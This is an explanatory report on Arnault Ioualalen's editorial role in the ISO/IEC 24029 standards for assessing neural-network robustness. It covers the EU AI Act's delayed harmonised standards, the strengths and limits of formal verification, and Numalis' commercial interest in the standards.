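Ioualalen's main work in standardisation is the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Much less is public about his contribution to the European standards for the AI Act.

### His roles on the committees

| Role | Earliest date | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in SC 42 | February 2020 | Numalis |
| Editor of Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 | March 2021 | Numalis |
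| Editor of the whole series | About 2024 | Numalis and his SIDO biography |
| Contributor to JTC 21 | About 2024 | Numalis and his SIDO biography |
| Work with AFNOR | Unknown | His World AI Cannes biography |
| Work with the health authority HAS | Unknown | His World AI Cannes biography |

He probably started working on AI standards before 2020. When Part 1 came out, Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) credited him as editor, mentioned several years of international coordination and called the document the first AI standard "pushed by France".

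The evidence for all of these roles comes from Numalis or from speaker biographies. ISO and IEC credit committees in their forewords, not individual editors. For Part 3, only Numalis names Ioualalen as editor, on a page that also gives the wrong publication years for Parts 1 and 2. An entry on StandICT.eu, the site of an EU programme that funds standards experts, lists Patrick Bezombes as the convenor for Part 3 and names no editor.

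His work with AFNOR fits his role in JTC 21. Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the University of Artois, explains in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French association for AI, that AFNOR's national AI commission organises French participation in JTC 21. His work with HAS, which evaluates medicines and medical devices, is harder to explain. The SIDO biography doesn't mention it, and what he did there is unconfirmed.

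### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

ISO and IEC published Part 1 on 10 March 2021 as a technical report. A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) suggests a workflow of six steps:

1. State the robustness goals and how to measure them.
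2. Plan the tests and the data they need.
3. Carry out the tests.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the chosen measures.
5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the system meets the goals, and return to an earlier step if it doesn't.

The goals have to be precise. Requiring a network to be robust to inputs unlike its training data is too vague, because the network might handle some of these inputs perfectly and fail on others.

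Part 1 covers three families of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data, formal methods prove a property over a whole set of inputs, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement, as in field trials. ISO/IEC recommends combining them, because each captures only some aspects of robustness.

CEN approved Part 1 as a European document on 17 December 2023, and JTC 21 adopted the international text, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 1 remained a technical report, so companies that follow it don't gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

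Part 2 is a full international standard on formal methods. National bodies voted on a draft between July and October 2022, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 1 August 2023. SC 42 prepared it with JTC 21.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes three basic steps. The assessor builds a mathematical model of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and uses a formal method to check it. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

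The assessor also has to define the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, through clear attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and a range of camera angles. Part 2 covers four properties:

| Property | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same across the domain |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the inputs change |
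| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most |
| Reachability | Whether a system controlled by the network can end up in certain states |

To assess a network's stability, the assessor must state the domain, the range of outputs and the expected property. An assessor who compares two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both. Passing a test with smaller disturbances therefore doesn't entitle a vendor to call its network more stable.

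The published text contains at least one apparent mistake, a note that seems to reverse the meaning of sensitivity. The text defines sensitivity as the extent to which outputs vary when inputs change, but the note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". Neither the editor nor the experts and national bodies that reviewed the text caught it.

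Part 3 deals with statistical methods and is still a draft. ISO/IEC lists the enquiry vote as closed, and Serbia's standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026. The result is unconfirmed.

The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), would require an assessor to:

- describe the intended domain and the disturbances the system is likely to meet;
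- set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing;
- measure the effect of each disturbance separately where possible, and of meaningful combinations;
- repeat the assessment during use, at intervals that depend on the risk.

Assessors can also test conditions outside the intended domain. For example, they might try Austrian German on a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Users would then know what to expect with Austrian speakers.

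The organisation chooses its own thresholds, so how strict the assessment is depends on the person who checks its justification for them. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95% of words right in a quiet room and 91% with background noise. It passes if the organisation allows a drop of up to five percentage points and fails if it allows only three.

One requirement in the draft is close to Ioualalen's research at Perpignan on reordering formulas. When engineers move a network to different hardware, the assessment must consider changes in the arithmetic and "the reordering of numerical expressions". The draft refers to Part 2 for details. Ioualalen may have suggested this passage, but no public document shows who did.

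### Robustness under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup systems. Providers of systems that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article doesn't specify how large a disturbance a system must withstand or require a mathematical proof.

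Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among ten areas for which the Commission has requested them. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, an authority that doubts whether a system built to the standard complies with the Act has to prove that it does not.

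This work is late. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

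The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other harmonised standards were still in development.

JTC 21 has changed its plans for robustness at least once. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* describes a single "Trustworthiness Framework" that covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In May 2025, the German standards body DIN listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. DIN now lists robustness as Part 5, a separate project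 that began on 4 August 2026.

That left about 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. ISO/IEC 24029-2 took more than 12 months from the start of its enquiry vote to publication, and a harmonised standard also needs the Commission's review. The schedule is tight even if JTC 21 can reuse earlier drafts.

Numalis says Ioualalen contributes to the framework's robustness requirements, which "will heavily rely on the ISO/IEC 24029 series". Such reliance is plausible, since the European Commission says international standards are preferred in European standardisation where they fit the Act. But the Commission requested EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on AI management, had different goals. ISO/IEC 24029 covers only neural networks, while the Act also applies to other kinds of AI, so JTC 21 would at least have to add to it.

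Outsiders can't check what Ioualalen contributed. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), the Ombudsman called for more openness.

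### His public case for formal methods

On 6 February 2020, Ioualalen spoke at a conference of AFNET, a French digital industry association, about using formal methods to validate the robustness of neural networks. The conference's theme was "Artificial Intelligence: a question of trust". Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen’s intervention at AFNET on standardization* summarises his argument that standardising this validation is essential if people are to have confidence in AI where safety requirements are high.

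On 7 November 2023, the day Numalis announced its funding round, he spoke on the French channel BFM Business about the company's mission to test and certify AI in French industry. He later discussed the AI Act, language models and ISO standards on a podcast, according to Numalis' *Exchange with Arnault Ioualalen*. Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen as a guest in Yuri & Betty*, an undated summary of another interview, presents regulation as a framework for both innovation and consumer safety.

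On 10 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, he joined a defence ministry round table at the École Militaire on how to evaluate and qualify AI models for defence and security. The other speakers came from the ministry's AI agency, the defence company Thales and the research institute SystemX. The next day he joined a panel on AI risks at Station F, a start-up campus. Numalis describes both events but doesn't report what he argued. There is no confirmed article on standardisation under his name, and no confirmed public statement from 2026.

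The main argument for formal methods is that testing can't cover enough inputs. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale image can stay the same or become one step brighter or darker, the image has 3⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 375 digits. A proof can cover every version. If 10,000 random tests find no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 versions fail, and an attacker would look for those versions.

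The first difficulty is computing time. Many neurons either pass on their input or output zero, and an exact method may have to consider both cases. With 50 neurons that could go either way, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, over a thousand trillion. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of such neurons. Abstract interpretation is much faster, but its wider bounds more often leave the result inconclusive.

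In Part 2, ISO/IEC says that formal methods can have trouble with large networks but apply to all types of neural network. This is optimistic in practice, because Numalis itself described its work on language models as research.

Even for small networks, a proof covers only the chosen region of inputs. A proof that a network still recognises a car when the picture is turned by up to five degrees doesn't cover a turn of six degrees or a picture of another car. The assessor can repeat the proof for thousands of pictures, but those are still a sample. Part 2 also acknowledges this limit.

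Proofs about a whole domain are more realistic when each input has a clear physical meaning. ISO/IEC gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where an assessor can specify which input values are valid. Ioualalen's case is therefore strongest for small networks that process measurements such as distance and speed, and weakest for large models that process photographs or text. Statistical tests of those large models can cover a much wider range of conditions and find counterexamples, but they can't guarantee that none remain.

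### Editing a standard and selling the tool

Numalis has a commercial interest in these standards. On the same page that presents his role as editor, Numalis recommends Saimple to companies that need to comply with robustness requirements. Abstract interpretation, the method behind Saimple, is one of the techniques in Part 2. Relevance, one of the four properties, is close to what Saimple displays in its relevance masks. Even a neutral standard on formal methods would help Numalis by making more buyers aware of these methods.

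But the series doesn't look like an attempt to favour one product. Part 2 also covers solvers and model checking, which other toolmakers can offer, and it doesn't require anyone to choose formal methods over tests. In Part 1, ISO/IEC calls statistical methods the most common approach, and Part 3 is devoted to them.

Expert consensus and national votes protect well against a biased clause, but less well against an interest that most participants share. If many of the experts work for companies that sell AI testing, few will object to a standard that calls for more testing.

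Ho-Dac raised a related concern in 2023, writing that JTC 21's working groups consisted mostly of representatives of large technology companies, many of them from outside Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that these companies try to keep the rules weak. Euronews (2025) reported that civil society made up only 9% of JTC 21's members.

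Numalis doesn't fit this criticism well. It is a small European company, and according to the JRC, the EU's research centre, the Commission explicitly asked for measures to help such companies participate. Numalis also has an incentive to favour stricter robustness requirements, since they would probably bring it more customers.

The conflict of interest would matter most if JTC 21 required formal proof in the harmonised standard on robustness, because companies would have a legal reason to buy tools like Saimple. The Commission could still refuse to reference such a standard, and its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers. But unless the committee publishes its minutes, the public can't see whether Ioualalen argued for such a requirement or whether anyone opposed him.
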